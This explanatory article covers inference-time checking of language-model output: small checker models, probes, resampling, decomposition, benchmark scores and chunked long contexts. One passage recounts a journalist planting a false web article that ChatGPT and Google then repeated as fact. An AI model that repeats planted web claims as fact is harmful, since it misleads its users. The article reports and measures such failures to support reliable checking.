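# Checking a Large Model's Output at Inference Time: Small Checker Models, Resampling, Self-Review and Decomposition

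## What is checked at inference time, and against what?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. During training, its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, using a very large body of text. Inference comes afterward, when the finished model answers a request with its weights unchanged. Extra computation at either stage can improve the answers. In *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) surveys methods that use extra computation at inference, and reports that work on such methods for a book chapter raised one model's accuracy from about 15% to around 52%.

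Part of the computation at inference time can go into longer reasoning before the model answers, and part into checking its output. The generator is the model whose output needs checking, and a checker is any model or program that accepts or rejects that output (many papers use the word "verifier"). A checker can be very small and specialised, or it can be a general-purpose language model prompted to grade the output, called an AI judge.

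### Why a strong model still needs checking

Models that help prove famous conjectures still sometimes get easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam above them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. A stricter measure calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four variants in a group four times. On that measure, the average for those five models fell to 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind Astra on single tries and 29 points behind on the stricter measure, partly because it refused some questions.

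If a model were right 97% of the time and its failures were independent, all sixteen of sixteen answers would be correct only about 61% of the time. The best models beat that figure because their failures are concentrated on particular questions. On average across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking again can expose an unstable answer, but it does much less for a question that the model misses every time. When Kelly and colleagues allowed the top five models four tries at a question and counted any correct try as a success, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

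The 86% doesn't measure everyday success, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one model from an earlier panel had failed. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. On the text-only groups, the nine best models got all sixteen answers right between 83% and 97% of the time. Human raters with pen and paper answered 91% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had dropped every question that more than one of the four raters missed. Many of the models' errors are small and easy for a reader to miss. In 40% of the failed cases, by an AI judge's count, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

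A model can still invent answers when it has the right document in front of it. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (March 2026) includes questions about things that do not exist, where the only good response is to decline. Given 32,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one, so roughly a 40-page report), only 7 of 35 models invented answers to fewer than 10% of these questions, even at each model's best settings. At 200,000 tokens, the best model invented answers to 10.25% of them. Stronger models have appeared since, so the exact rates have probably changed.

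### Support, truth and correct solutions

Suppose a model is given a city water utility's 40-page annual review and asked how much water leaked away last year and what the repairs cost. It answers: "Leaks took 14% of the supply. Repairs cost $3.6 million, 20% more than the year before." Whether that answer is right depends on what one checks it against.

One can check an answer against its context, the text it should rest on, which here is the review. A claim is a statement in the answer that one can check by itself, usually a sentence or a single fact. The context supports a claim when it entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the context is. The utility printed the 14% on page 9 and the $3.6 million on page 31, so both claims pass. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small model trained for this one judgement, defines the task as a function M(D, c) that returns 1 if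 document D supports claim c and 0 otherwise. A claim therefore gets a 0 if the document contradicts it, and also if the document neither supports nor contradicts it.

A checker that reads only the review cannot find out whether 14% of the water really leaked. That depends on the utility's meters and on the honesty of whoever wrote the review. An experiment by Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, illustrates the problem, though it was meant to test something else. Germain published an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put Germain first, and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. A checker that compared the claim that Germain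 won with the article would be correct to accept it, because the article supports the claim even though it is false.

The opposite mismatch, a true claim that the source does not support, is also common. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define both standards in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Let R be a reference text and c any claim in the answer. By the standard of support, an answer fails if R ⊭ c (the reference does not entail the claim) for even one claim. By the standard of factual correctness, an answer fails only if R ⊨ ¬c (the reference contradicts the claim) for some claim, or if some specific factual claim is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails the first standard but passes the second.

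Valjakka and colleagues measured how many errors this causes. They collected 900 answers to quiz-style questions with short reference answers, had a person label each one for factual correctness, and asked AI judges to do the same under different prompts. When the prompt stressed support from the reference, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 of the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B. When the prompt distinguished a missing fact from a contradicted one, it wrongly flagged 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording, wrongly flagging 27 under the first prompt and 17 under the second. In a separate test, the researchers removed the extra detail from answers judged under the support prompt, and the share of correct answers flagged fell from 53% to 23%. This is decent evidence that the extra detail caused many of the wrong flags.

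Support is still a valid standard, and Valjakka and colleagues accept that it is often the intended one for summaries and for answers drawn from retrieved documents. Checking for support can also catch cases where a model ignores the text it was supposed to use but still happens to be right. As *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) points out, a test of correctness alone cannot tell such cases from proper use of the source.

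The "20% more" in the utility answer needs a different sort of check, because no sentence in the review contains that figure. Verifying it means finding last year's $3.0 million in an appendix and doing the division. In mathematics and programming, the whole task is to check working of this kind, and there may be no source text. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies checkers for such problems. The checker receives a problem and a proposed solution and returns a verdict without seeing the known answer, which the researchers hold back for scoring. They count a solution as correct when its final answer matches the known one, even if the reasoning is bad. Checking these problems can be far easier than solving them. For example, it is hard to find the prime factors of a large number but easy to multiply proposed factors and compare the product with that number.

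Some researchers use "hallucination" for statements that the source does not support, and others use it for statements that are false, so a score for "hallucination detection" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the labels follow.

### Four ways to check the answer

The most direct method is to use a second model, often much smaller than the generator, as a checker. The checker reads the claim "Repairs cost $3.6 million" alongside the relevant page of the review and accepts or rejects the claim.

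Resampling means asking the generator the same question several times. If nine out of ten answers give $3.6 million and one gives $6.3 million, the one that differs is suspect. Another option is to run all ten through a checker and keep the answers it accepts. Because the checker accepts some wrong answers, generating more samples can improve the quality of the accepted answers only up to a point.

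In self-review, the generator is given its own answer, perhaps with the review attached, and asked to find mistakes and rewrite the answer. This needs no second model, but it relies on the model that made an error to find it.

Decomposition splits the work into pieces before checking it. The utility answer splits into three claims (the leak rate, the repair cost, the increase), and the task splits into finding two figures and dividing one by the other. The number of pieces grows quickly with longer answers. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words containing 26 to 41 facts, so comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

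A system can combine these methods. For example, it might split an answer into claims, run a small checker model on each, and ask the generator to retry only the claims that fail.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker can reject a good output or accept a bad one, and any useful measure has to distinguish these two errors. The table uses results from Valjakka and colleagues to show how GPT-5.4 judged the 300 Llama-3-8B answers under the prompt that asked about factual correctness, with the human labels as the standard.

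| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 146 | 20 | 166 |
| Bad answers | 13 | 121 | 134 |

The true accept rate is the share of good answers the checker accepts, here 146 out of 166, or 88%. The false accept rate is the share of bad answers it accepts, here 13 out of 134, or about 10%. The 20 good answers it rejected are false alarms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the checker's accuracy on good answers and on bad ones, here ½ × (146/166 + 121/134), or 89%.

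With the support-style prompt, the same judge accepted only 56 of the 166 good answers and 1 of the 134 bad ones. Its false accept rate was below 1%, but because it rejected most of the good answers, its balanced accuracy was only 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would work for this table because good and bad answers are nearly equal in number. It is misleading when errors are rare. If 5 of 100 claims are bad, a program that accepts everything has an accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. When errors are rare, most flags can also be false alarms even if the checker wrongly flags few of the good claims. On those 100 claims, a checker with the rates in the table would raise about 16 flags, and only 4 or 5 would be real errors.

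Papers define a "positive" differently, so their figures need converting before they can be compared. Zhou and colleagues count an accepted solution as a positive, so their true positive rate is the true accept rate. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) and Valjakka and colleagues count a hallucinated answer as a positive, so a "false positive" is a false alarm. *MiniCheck* uses both definitions. It codes supported claims as 1, but in its introduction it calls for a low false positive rate because most generated statements are correct, which only makes sense if a positive is a flag.

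*HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, also treats a flag as the positive result. On a set of genuine reviews in which experts had found 20 hallucinations, Claude Opus 4.7 had a true-positive rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 0.3%, meaning that it accepted 3 of the 20 bad items and rejected 0.3% of the good ones. A version of the smaller model Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned for the task, accepted none of the bad items but rejected 22% of the good ones. Their balanced accuracies are close, at 92% and 89%, even though they make different kinds of errors. Someone who must read every flagged passage would much prefer the first, and someone who must avoid misses would lean towards the second, though 20 hallucinations are too few to estimate either model's miss rate reliably.

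## How does a small model decide whether a document supports a claim?

Nearly every checker first computes a score z to judge whether a document D supports a claim c. *MiniCheck* writes this step as M(D, c) → z, and the claim passes if z is greater than a threshold t. For scores between 0 and 1, t is usually 0.5. When several documents might hold the evidence, the checker scores the claim against each one and keeps the highest score, so the claim passes if any single document supports it.

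If D is page 31 of the water utility's review, a good checker might give "Repairs cost $3.6 million" a score of 0.97 and "Repairs cost $6.3 million" a score of 0.04. A higher threshold lowers the false accept rate but causes more false alarms. According to *MiniCheck*, most checkers return scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold have little effect. Checkers differ mainly in how they compute z.

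### Encoders trained on entailment

An encoder is a language model that turns text into a list of numbers rather than writing text. Developers build a checker from one by joining the document and the claim into a single input and adding a small final layer that converts the encoder's numbers into a score. The early training data came from natural language inference, a research task in which people label whether one short text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither.

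These data were a poor match for the errors that language models make. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters (weights), trained on 1.7 million examples, reached a balanced accuracy of only 61.0%. AlignScore, an encoder with 355 million parameters and a broader mix of training data, reached 70.4%.

An even smaller encoder can do useful work if its training examples contain the right kind of error. Yamada and Arase (2025), in *Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation*, started from an encoder with 125 million parameters. They trained it on RAGTruth, a collection of almost 18,000 answers, summaries and descriptions from six older models in which annotators marked the unsupported passages. Alongside the usual training on right and wrong verdicts, they added a term that compares three texts at a time:

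max(0, α + d(source, faithful output) − d(source, unfaithful output))

Here d is the distance between the encoder's vectors for two texts, and α is a fixed margin. The term is zero only when the unfaithful output is at least α farther from the source than the faithful one, so training pushes the two kinds of output apart.

The resulting encoder scored an F1 of 69.5, against 68.8 for GPT-4o with a prompt. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are real errors) with recall (the share of bad outputs that get a flag). GPT-4o had higher precision, at 86% against 60%, while the encoder had higher recall, at 83% against 57%. On summaries the encoder did much worse than GPT-4o, with an F1 of 41.4 against 63.6. Yamada and Arase suspect that comparing a long article with a short summary is too hard for a model of this size.

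### Taggers that mark the unsupported words

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show where a mistake is. A tagger labels each token of the answer separately, so in "Repairs cost $6.3 million" it could mark just the figure. In 2025, Ádám Kovács and Gábor Recski introduced LettuceDetect, a tagger they built by fine-tuning a long-input encoder on RAGTruth's marked passages. It has versions with 150 million and 396 million parameters, and processes the context and answer in a single pass.

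Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, tested the tagger on 2,700 RAGTruth responses that neither version had trained on, scoring each response by its most suspicious passage. The larger version reached an AUROC of 0.864. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad response gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the measure doesn't depend on a threshold. The tagger was best on descriptions of structured records (0.897), where the output largely repeats names and figures from the source, and worst on summaries (0.746). Rathmayr and colleagues think that taggers depend on surface evidence and can miss a fluent paraphrase of something that isn't in the source.

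### Small models that answer yes or no

A generative checker is a small but otherwise ordinary language model. Its prompt contains the document, the claim and a question about whether the document supports the claim. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of "yes" can serve directly as the score z.

*Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (Cheung, 2025) tested this with two models of about 1.5 and 2.4 billion parameters on questions about a retailer's staff handbook. The system splits each answer into sentences, averages the two models' scores for each sentence, and combines the sentence scores with a harmonic mean, so a single low score sharply lowers the result. Answers that were wrong throughout were easy to distinguish from correct ones, with every method reaching an F1 of at least 0.89. For partly wrong answers, such as one that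 gives the right opening hours but the wrong days, the best method reached 0.81. The test had only a little over 100 sets of questions, and Cheung chose the thresholds that gave the best results on them, so real performance would probably be lower.

### Reading a model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations or hidden states. A yes-or-no answer uses only the information that reaches the last layer. The middle layers may hold more information about whether a response fits its source, and a very simple classifier called a probe can extract it.

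Most earlier probes used the generator's activations. That requires access to the generator's weights, which companies often keep private, and every new generator needs a new probe. Rathmayr and colleagues avoid both problems by using a separate "observer" model, which processes the context, the question and the finished response without generating any text. They average the observer's activations at a layer near the middle over the tokens of the response to get a single vector h. The probability that the response is unsupported is σ(w·h + b), where w and b are parameters fitted on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1.

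The probe reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 with four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Asking the same models directly whether the response contained anything unsupported gave only 0.418 to 0.728. Some of that gap may come from the prompt, because the researchers used one prompt for all four models and one model did worse than guessing. The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck model scored 0.663 on the same responses. That comparison favours the probe, because MiniCheck was built to judge single sentences and, unlike the probe, had not trained on RAGTruth.

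The probe and the tagger seem to catch different errors, since averaging their scores raised the AUROC to 0.924. The probe's biggest advantage over LettuceDetect was on summaries. On a second benchmark, HaluEval, however, the probe transferred less well to summaries, scoring only 0.643 to 0.704, compared with 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering.

### How MiniCheck made its training data

Labeling real model errors by hand is slow, and most of the resulting datasets are large enough only for testing. MiniCheck (2024) instead used GPT-4 to construct errors for training. It is no longer among the top checkers, but its method influenced many later ones.

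The first route goes from a claim to a document. Take the claim "The Elm Street main burst in March and flooded a school."

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts: the main burst in March, and the burst flooded a school.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the first fact these could be "The Elm Street main burst on the day the new treatment plant opened" and "The new treatment plant opened in March."
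3. GPT-4 writes a document that works in all four sentences in its own words, without spelling out the conclusions. This document and the claim make a supported example.
4. To get an unsupported example, the procedure drops one sentence, say the one that dates the plant's opening, and GPT-4 writes a new document from the other three. The missing fact might still follow from what is left, so GPT-4 tests it against the remaining sentence of the pair and the claim's other facts. The example stays in the dataset only if the fact no longer follows.
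5. The procedure merges every possible subset of the facts into a shorter claim. The new document still supports "The burst flooded a school" but does not support any version that mentions March.

As a result, the same claim appears with both labels, paired with almost identical documents. Counting shared words hardly helps to distinguish the labels, so the model has to learn to check whether the evidence for each fact is complete.

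GPT-4's documents don't read quite like real ones, so the second method starts from human-written documents. It cuts a document into three chunks, has GPT-4 summarise each in one sentence, and splits that sentence into facts. It then deletes each chunk's sentences one at a time, checking after each deletion which facts the rest of the chunk still supports. Finally, it compares each summary sentence with the other two chunks, which may repeat some of its information in different words.

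The two routes produced about 14,000 examples. The developers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, chosen because earlier models had got them wrong, and fine-tuned three models. The largest, with 770 million parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on a new benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. GPT-4 reached 75.3% but cost more than 400 times as much. The same base model trained only on the entailment dataset got 61.4%. When the developers trained the finished AlignScore model further on only the 14,000 synthetic examples, its score rose from 70.4% to 72.7%. The synthetic data clearly helped, though AlignScore had most of its ability before this extra training. Splitting each claim into facts before checking made the 770-million-parameter model slightly worse.

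### LLM-AggreFact and the current scores

LLM-AggreFact is now the standard test for this task. It combines existing datasets in which people had labelled whether a document supports a claim. The documents include news articles, interviews, meeting transcripts and web pages, and most of the claims come from language models. The original version had ten datasets and about 13,000 test claims. The maintainers later added RAGTruth (*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*), and the test set now has 29,320 claims. The test uses one threshold for all claims, but the maintainers recommend trying a separate threshold for each kind of text in real use.

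The headline score is the balanced accuracy averaged over the eleven datasets with equal weight. RAGTruth's 16,371 claims therefore count as much in total as the 358 from WiCE, a set of Wikipedia sentences with their cited sources.

The table shows the six highest averages on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026, as reproduced in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), along with scores on three of the eleven datasets.

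| Model | Parameters | Average | RAGTruth | CNN news summaries | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 27B | 79.5 | 90.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 27B | 79.0 | 87.3 | 67.3 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 27B | 78.7 | 89.0 | 65.5 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | not public | 78.7 | 87.0 | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | not public | 78.5 | 89.2 | 63.9 | 60.2 |
| nimble-v4 | 9B | 77.8 | 88.9 | 67.8 | 60.1 |

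The top five are within one point of each other. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which combines three commercial models, scored 79.51, with a 95% interval about two points wide, so the order of the top few is unreliable. Scores vary much more between datasets, with all six models close to 90% on RAGTruth and close to 60% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions that specialists wrote. Faulty labels may cause some of the difficulty.

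Hobbs and Hinson describe the top five as decision models, which companies began to sell in 2026. The user supplies a text, a question and a list of allowed answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. This is similar to reading the probability of "yes" from a small generative checker. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed 28 papers from the first days after the release of Jev, a commercial decision model. They found no sign that this form of output makes a model more accurate than reading label probabilities directly from an ordinary model. The clearest gains were in speed and price. If their finding about accuracy holds, the high scores come from the training and the underlying models, which have 27 billion parameters and are far bigger than MiniCheck.

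The averages also don't show how many unsupported claims a checker accepts. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev and GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Their balanced accuracies were almost equal, at 73.3% and 73.8%, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%. On the full test set, Hobbs and Hinson found that one of the decision models in their system, used alone, accepted 89% of the supported claims but also 33% of the unsupported ones, averaged over the datasets.

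### Writing a rationale before the verdict

The checkers described so far give only a verdict. ThinknCheck, a 1-billion-parameter model from April 2026, first writes a short explanation and then answers yes or no. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (*ThinknCheck*, 2026) built its training set from the 30,400 claims in LLM-AggreFact's development split, the part of the benchmark set aside for building systems. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step explanation and a verdict for each claim, and the researchers kept the 24,100 cases where its verdict matched the human label. They then fine-tuned a compressed version of Google's Gemma 3 to produce both the explanation and the verdict.

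ThinknCheck scored 78.1% on the test set, compared with 77.4% for a newer MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters. ThinknCheck was not listed in the leaderboard's top six, although its score would have put it above the 9-billion-parameter nimble-v4. Its narrow lead over MiniCheck may be partly because it trained on claims from the same datasets as the test, while this MiniCheck trained on synthetic examples. The lead was much wider on SciFact, a set of scientific claims from outside the benchmark, where ThinknCheck scored 64.7% and MiniCheck scored 50.0%.

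Rao and colleagues also trained a verdict-only version on the same claims, and its score fell to 57.5%. They conclude that the reasoning step is essential, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Gemma 3 scored 55.7% before any fine-tuning, so training on 24,100 labelled examples had barely improved the verdict-only version. MiniCheck's smaller models had passed 72% on the original benchmark without rationales. On SciFact the verdict-only version scored 21.7%, far below chance, which suggests that something else went wrong, perhaps that its answers were in an unusable format. The experiment shows that rationales helped this model with this training method, but not that every small checker needs them.

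The gain came from training the small model on good examples of reasoning. Prompting the original Gemma 3 to think step by step, without this training, lowered its score from 55.7% to 51.4%.

Rao and colleagues sorted ThinknCheck's rationales by length into ten equal groups to see how much reasoning works best. Balanced accuracy was highest in the middle groups. With very short rationales, the model accepted claims too readily, often because they shared words with the document, and with very long ones it rejected too many supported claims.

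The model chose how long to make each rationale, so length may not be the cause of the lower accuracy. A claim that needs evidence from five places will tend to get a long rationale and be harder to judge, so accuracy would be lower for long rationales even if the extra words did no harm. Making the model write short, medium and long rationales for the same claims would test this. Until someone does that, there is little reason to expect that cutting off long rationales would improve the verdicts.

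### Naming the type of error

If a checker outputs only "unsupported", the reader has to work out what is wrong. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to go through an answer sentence by sentence and report the relevant evidence, the type of error, a justification and a correction. Their method of making training data resembles MiniCheck's, but it changes the claim and not the document. A large model writes a supported claim, introduces a specified type of error into it, and explains the change. The checker is trained to produce that explanation as its justification and the original sentence as its correction.

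The table gives an invented example of each type of error. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o (given one worked example) and the better of the two trained models named the error correctly.

| Type of error | Source | Faulty claim | GPT-4o | InFi-Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action or relation | The utility repaired the main | The utility replaced the main | 85% | 94% |
| Person or thing | The Elm Street main burst | The Oak Street main burst | 62% | 92% |
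| Time, place or manner | It burst in March | It burst in May | 45% | 88% |
| Reference | The utility hired a contractor, who found the leak | The utility found the leak | 75% | 100% |
| Logical link | The burst caused the pressure drop | The pressure drop caused the burst | 0% | 89% |
| Added detail | The main burst | The main, which was 90 years old, burst | 95% | 97% |

GPT-4o may have rejected some of the claims with logical-link errors despite scoring 0% on them, because rejecting a claim but naming the wrong error type also counts as a failure. The trained models also had an advantage, because the same procedure produced their training data and the test. They averaged 91% and 92% over all six error types and the error-free claims. When Bai and colleagues had a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write the errors, the averages fell to 81% and 82%, still far ahead of the best prompted model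 at 45%. But the lead nearly disappeared on FRANK, an outside benchmark with human labels for the same types. On the simpler question of whether a claim contained any error, the better checker scored about 77% and GPT-5 scored 76.5%.

Learning the error types seems to help with yes-or-no checking. On six outside datasets, the better InFi-Checker model averaged 83.7 on a version of F1 that weights both verdicts equally. MiniCheck scored 81.4 and GPT-5 scored 85.9. InFi-Checker's 8-billion-parameter base model scored 72.5 before training. Training it on the same examples with only two labels, "hallucinated" and "no error", gave a much lower average than training it with the error types. The other InFi-Checker, built on Llama 3.1, scored 77.5, so the method doesn't always beat MiniCheck.

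### Typical errors

Rao and colleagues found that ThinknCheck's most common mistake on LLM-AggreFact was treating shared words as support. If the review says that the utility considered replacing the Elm Street main, the claim that it replaced the main repeats nearly every word but is unsupported. Training can make this mistake more common. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct verdicts in the right format without showing it example explanations. The resulting model was less accurate than ThinknCheck and often judged a claim to be supported simply because it reused phrases from the document.

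Failing to combine facts was nearly as common. *MiniCheck* gives an example from an interview about airlines. One speaker says that airlines will blame their delays on the weather and labour problems. The other replies that the weather is understandable but that labour is within the airlines' control. A summary states that experts disagree with the airlines about both. The summary is wrong about the weather, and to notice this a checker has to connect the reply with the earlier remark and consider each cause separately.

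Negation and dates are hard to check because a small change in wording reverses the verdict. They accounted for about a third of ThinknCheck's errors on SciFact. Hedged statements raise a similar problem. Some of the errors that Bai and colleagues constructed removed the hedge, for example by turning a company's forecast of growth into a statement that it grew.

Small checkers do barely better than guessing on arithmetic. Rao and colleagues turned 1,317 school mathematics problems into documents, each with one correct and one incorrect claim about the answer. ThinknCheck judged 52.2% of the claims correctly and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck 51.3%, where guessing gives 50%. The statement that the utility's repairs cost "20% more than the year before" is this kind of claim, so a score of 0.9 from either model would be little evidence that the document supports it. A version of ThinknCheck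 with about 400 arithmetic and 600 scientific examples added to its training reached 61.0%, which is still poor. Rao and colleagues suggest giving the checker a calculator.

Simply comparing digits is not a good substitute. Hobbs and Hinson's system had a rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source. On the test set, the rule correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

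A single wrong detail in a long, mostly accurate text is also easy to miss. In the CNN part of LLM-AggreFact, each claim is a whole summary, several sentences long, and only 57 of the 558 are unsupported. One of the decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested caught 21 of the 57. Their full system, which checks each part of the claim separately, caught 33. Many of the additional errors it caught were swapped sides in a dispute, wrong times or wrong quantities.

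Stricter checking typically errs by rejecting a fair paraphrase or insisting on a trivial detail. Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted only 71% of the supported claims in WiCE, while the single decision model accepted 88%. Excessive caution was also ThinknCheck's most common error on SciFact, accounting for 41% of its mistakes, because scientific papers often support a claim in quite different words.

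## How is a long context searched for the evidence?

The water utility's 40-page review is about 32,000 tokens long, and many small checkers can take only 512 tokens at a time. Newer encoders can take about 8,000, which is still too few for many documents. Contracts often have 15,000 to 30,000 tokens and regulatory filings can have more than 100,000, as Liu, He and colleagues note in *Fast and Faithful* (2026).

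The usual remedy is to cut the context into chunks D₁ to Dₙ and treat them like separate documents, so that a claim c keeps its highest score:

score(c) = max [M(D₁, c), M(D₂, c), …, M(Dₙ, c)]

The table shows an example from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), which compared each sentence of a summary with each sentence of a very short document.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
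|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The highest scores correctly show that the document supports the first two summary sentences but not the third. When the same entailment model received the whole document and the whole summary, it gave them a score of 0.91 and missed the error. Checking in pieces can therefore help even when everything fits in the model's input.

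Single sentences are usually too small, though. Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, point out that a claim may rest on three sentences together, so comparing it with each one separately gives artificially low scores. Comparing sentence by sentence also takes a separate model run for every pair. They used much larger chunks instead. The utility's review would split into about 50 chunks of 500 words.

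Keeping the highest score works better than averaging because most of a long document has nothing to do with any given claim. In *Provenance*, Sankararaman, Yasin and colleagues (2024) compared ways of combining the scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each come with ten sources. The maximum reached an AUROC of 0.809, an average weighted by relevance reached 0.252, and the minimum reached 0.227. The real gap is probably smaller, because the bad answers came from a different dataset that seems to have had one paragraph per question, so fewer irrelevant passages pulled down their averages. On another benchmark, HaluBench, the maximum led by much less, with 0.680 against 0.664 and 0.645 for the other two methods.

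### Evidence in several chunks

The maximum fails when a claim needs facts from different chunks. Yang and Huang (2026), in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, give a minimal example with the claim "Capital of CountryA is CityA." The statement "CityA is a capital city" gives this claim a score of 0.03, and "CityA is a city of CountryA" gives it 0.12. The two statements together give it 0.63. With a threshold of 0.5, the claim passes only if the checker sees both at once. (CityA could be the capital of a province, so a middling score is reasonable.)

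The evidence for a sentence in a summary of a long text often seems to be scattered across that text. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) compared each sentence in expert-written summaries of science-fiction stories with the most similar sentences in the story. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck gave the summaries an average score of 0.11 when it was given each story sentence alone, and 0.19 when it was also given two sentences on either side. For summaries of human rights judgments, the same change raised the average from 0.47 to 0.60. Nobody labelled these summaries for accuracy, so a higher score doesn't prove that the verdict is better. But most of the experts' claims are presumably accurate, and scores this low suggest that the method would reject many accurate claims.

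Yang and Huang try to solve the problem by putting related chunks back together before scoring:

1. The system cuts the documents into chunks of up to 256 tokens, and a small encoder turns each chunk into a vector.
2. It links every pair of chunks whose vectors are no farther apart than the average pair.
3. It finds the shortest path between every two chunks and counts how many of these paths use each link. A link with a high count tends to connect two clusters of related text.
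4. Each chunk starts in a group of its own. The system goes through the links from the highest count to the lowest and merges the two groups that each link connects, unless the result would exceed 1,024 tokens.
5. An entailment model scores the answer against each group. The system averages these scores, weighted by each group's relevance to the answer, and accepts the answer if the result is above 0.4.

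In one of their examples, the question is what football position the manager of the club Tianjin Quanjian used to hold. The reference answer is "Captain". One passage names Fabio Cannavaro as the manager, and another names him as a former captain. The answer scored no higher than 0.115 with any single passage, but 0.842 after the system merged these two.

On a test whose questions each need two documents, the system was 82.4% accurate and took 85 milliseconds per answer. Its entailment model alone scored 52.9%, barely better than guessing, and GPT-4o scored 81.2%. Yang and Huang's own figures contradict their claim that the system leads all other models with fewer than a billion parameters by more than 30 points. A 600-million-parameter model that reasons before answering scored 67.4%. The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck, which they list as having about a billion, scored 80.6% without grouping,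 though it took 165 milliseconds.

The grouping helps weak entailment models. Without it, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 82.7% to 63.1%. With MiniCheck as the entailment model, grouping raised accuracy on those questions by 6.7 points, but with an 11-billion-parameter model it lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

The system does badly on structured records. On RAGTruth it had an F1 of 85.8 for question answering and 73.7 for summaries, but only 41.0 for descriptions of such records. Flagging every description would have given an F1 of 78.3. The fields of a record often have little wording in common, so similarity is a poor guide to which fields belong together.

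### Extra chances for a false accept

Each additional chunk is another chance for the checker to find support that isn't there. Suppose a claim is bad and the checker wrongly accepts it on any one chunk with probability f. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of n chunks lets it through is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For f = 1% and n = 31, this is 1 − 0.99³¹, or about 27%. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the checker would need a false accept rate of about 0.03% per chunk.

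The checker's errors on the same claim are unlikely to be independent across chunks. It may wrongly accept a claim with the right names and a plausible figure on many chunks, but an absurd claim on none. In an extreme case, 5% of bad claims might be deceptive and have a 20% chance of being accepted on any given chunk, while the other 95% are never accepted. The average error rate per chunk is still 1%. Over 31 chunks, the checker accepts nearly all the deceptive claims at least once and none of the others, so the overall rate is about 5%. If it made the same errors on every chunk, the rate would stay at 1%.

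The available measurements don't show that chunking a document causes more false accepts than reading it whole. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on documents longer than 500 words, giving it each document both whole and in 500-word chunks. Chunking lowered the true accept rate on all 12 datasets and did not raise the false accept rate on any. The true accept rate fell most on WiCE, from 84.4% to 63.3%, while the false accept rate there fell from 13.5% to 9.4% and balanced accuracy from 85.5% to 76.9%. Balanced accuracy changed by two points or less on ten of the other 11 datasets.

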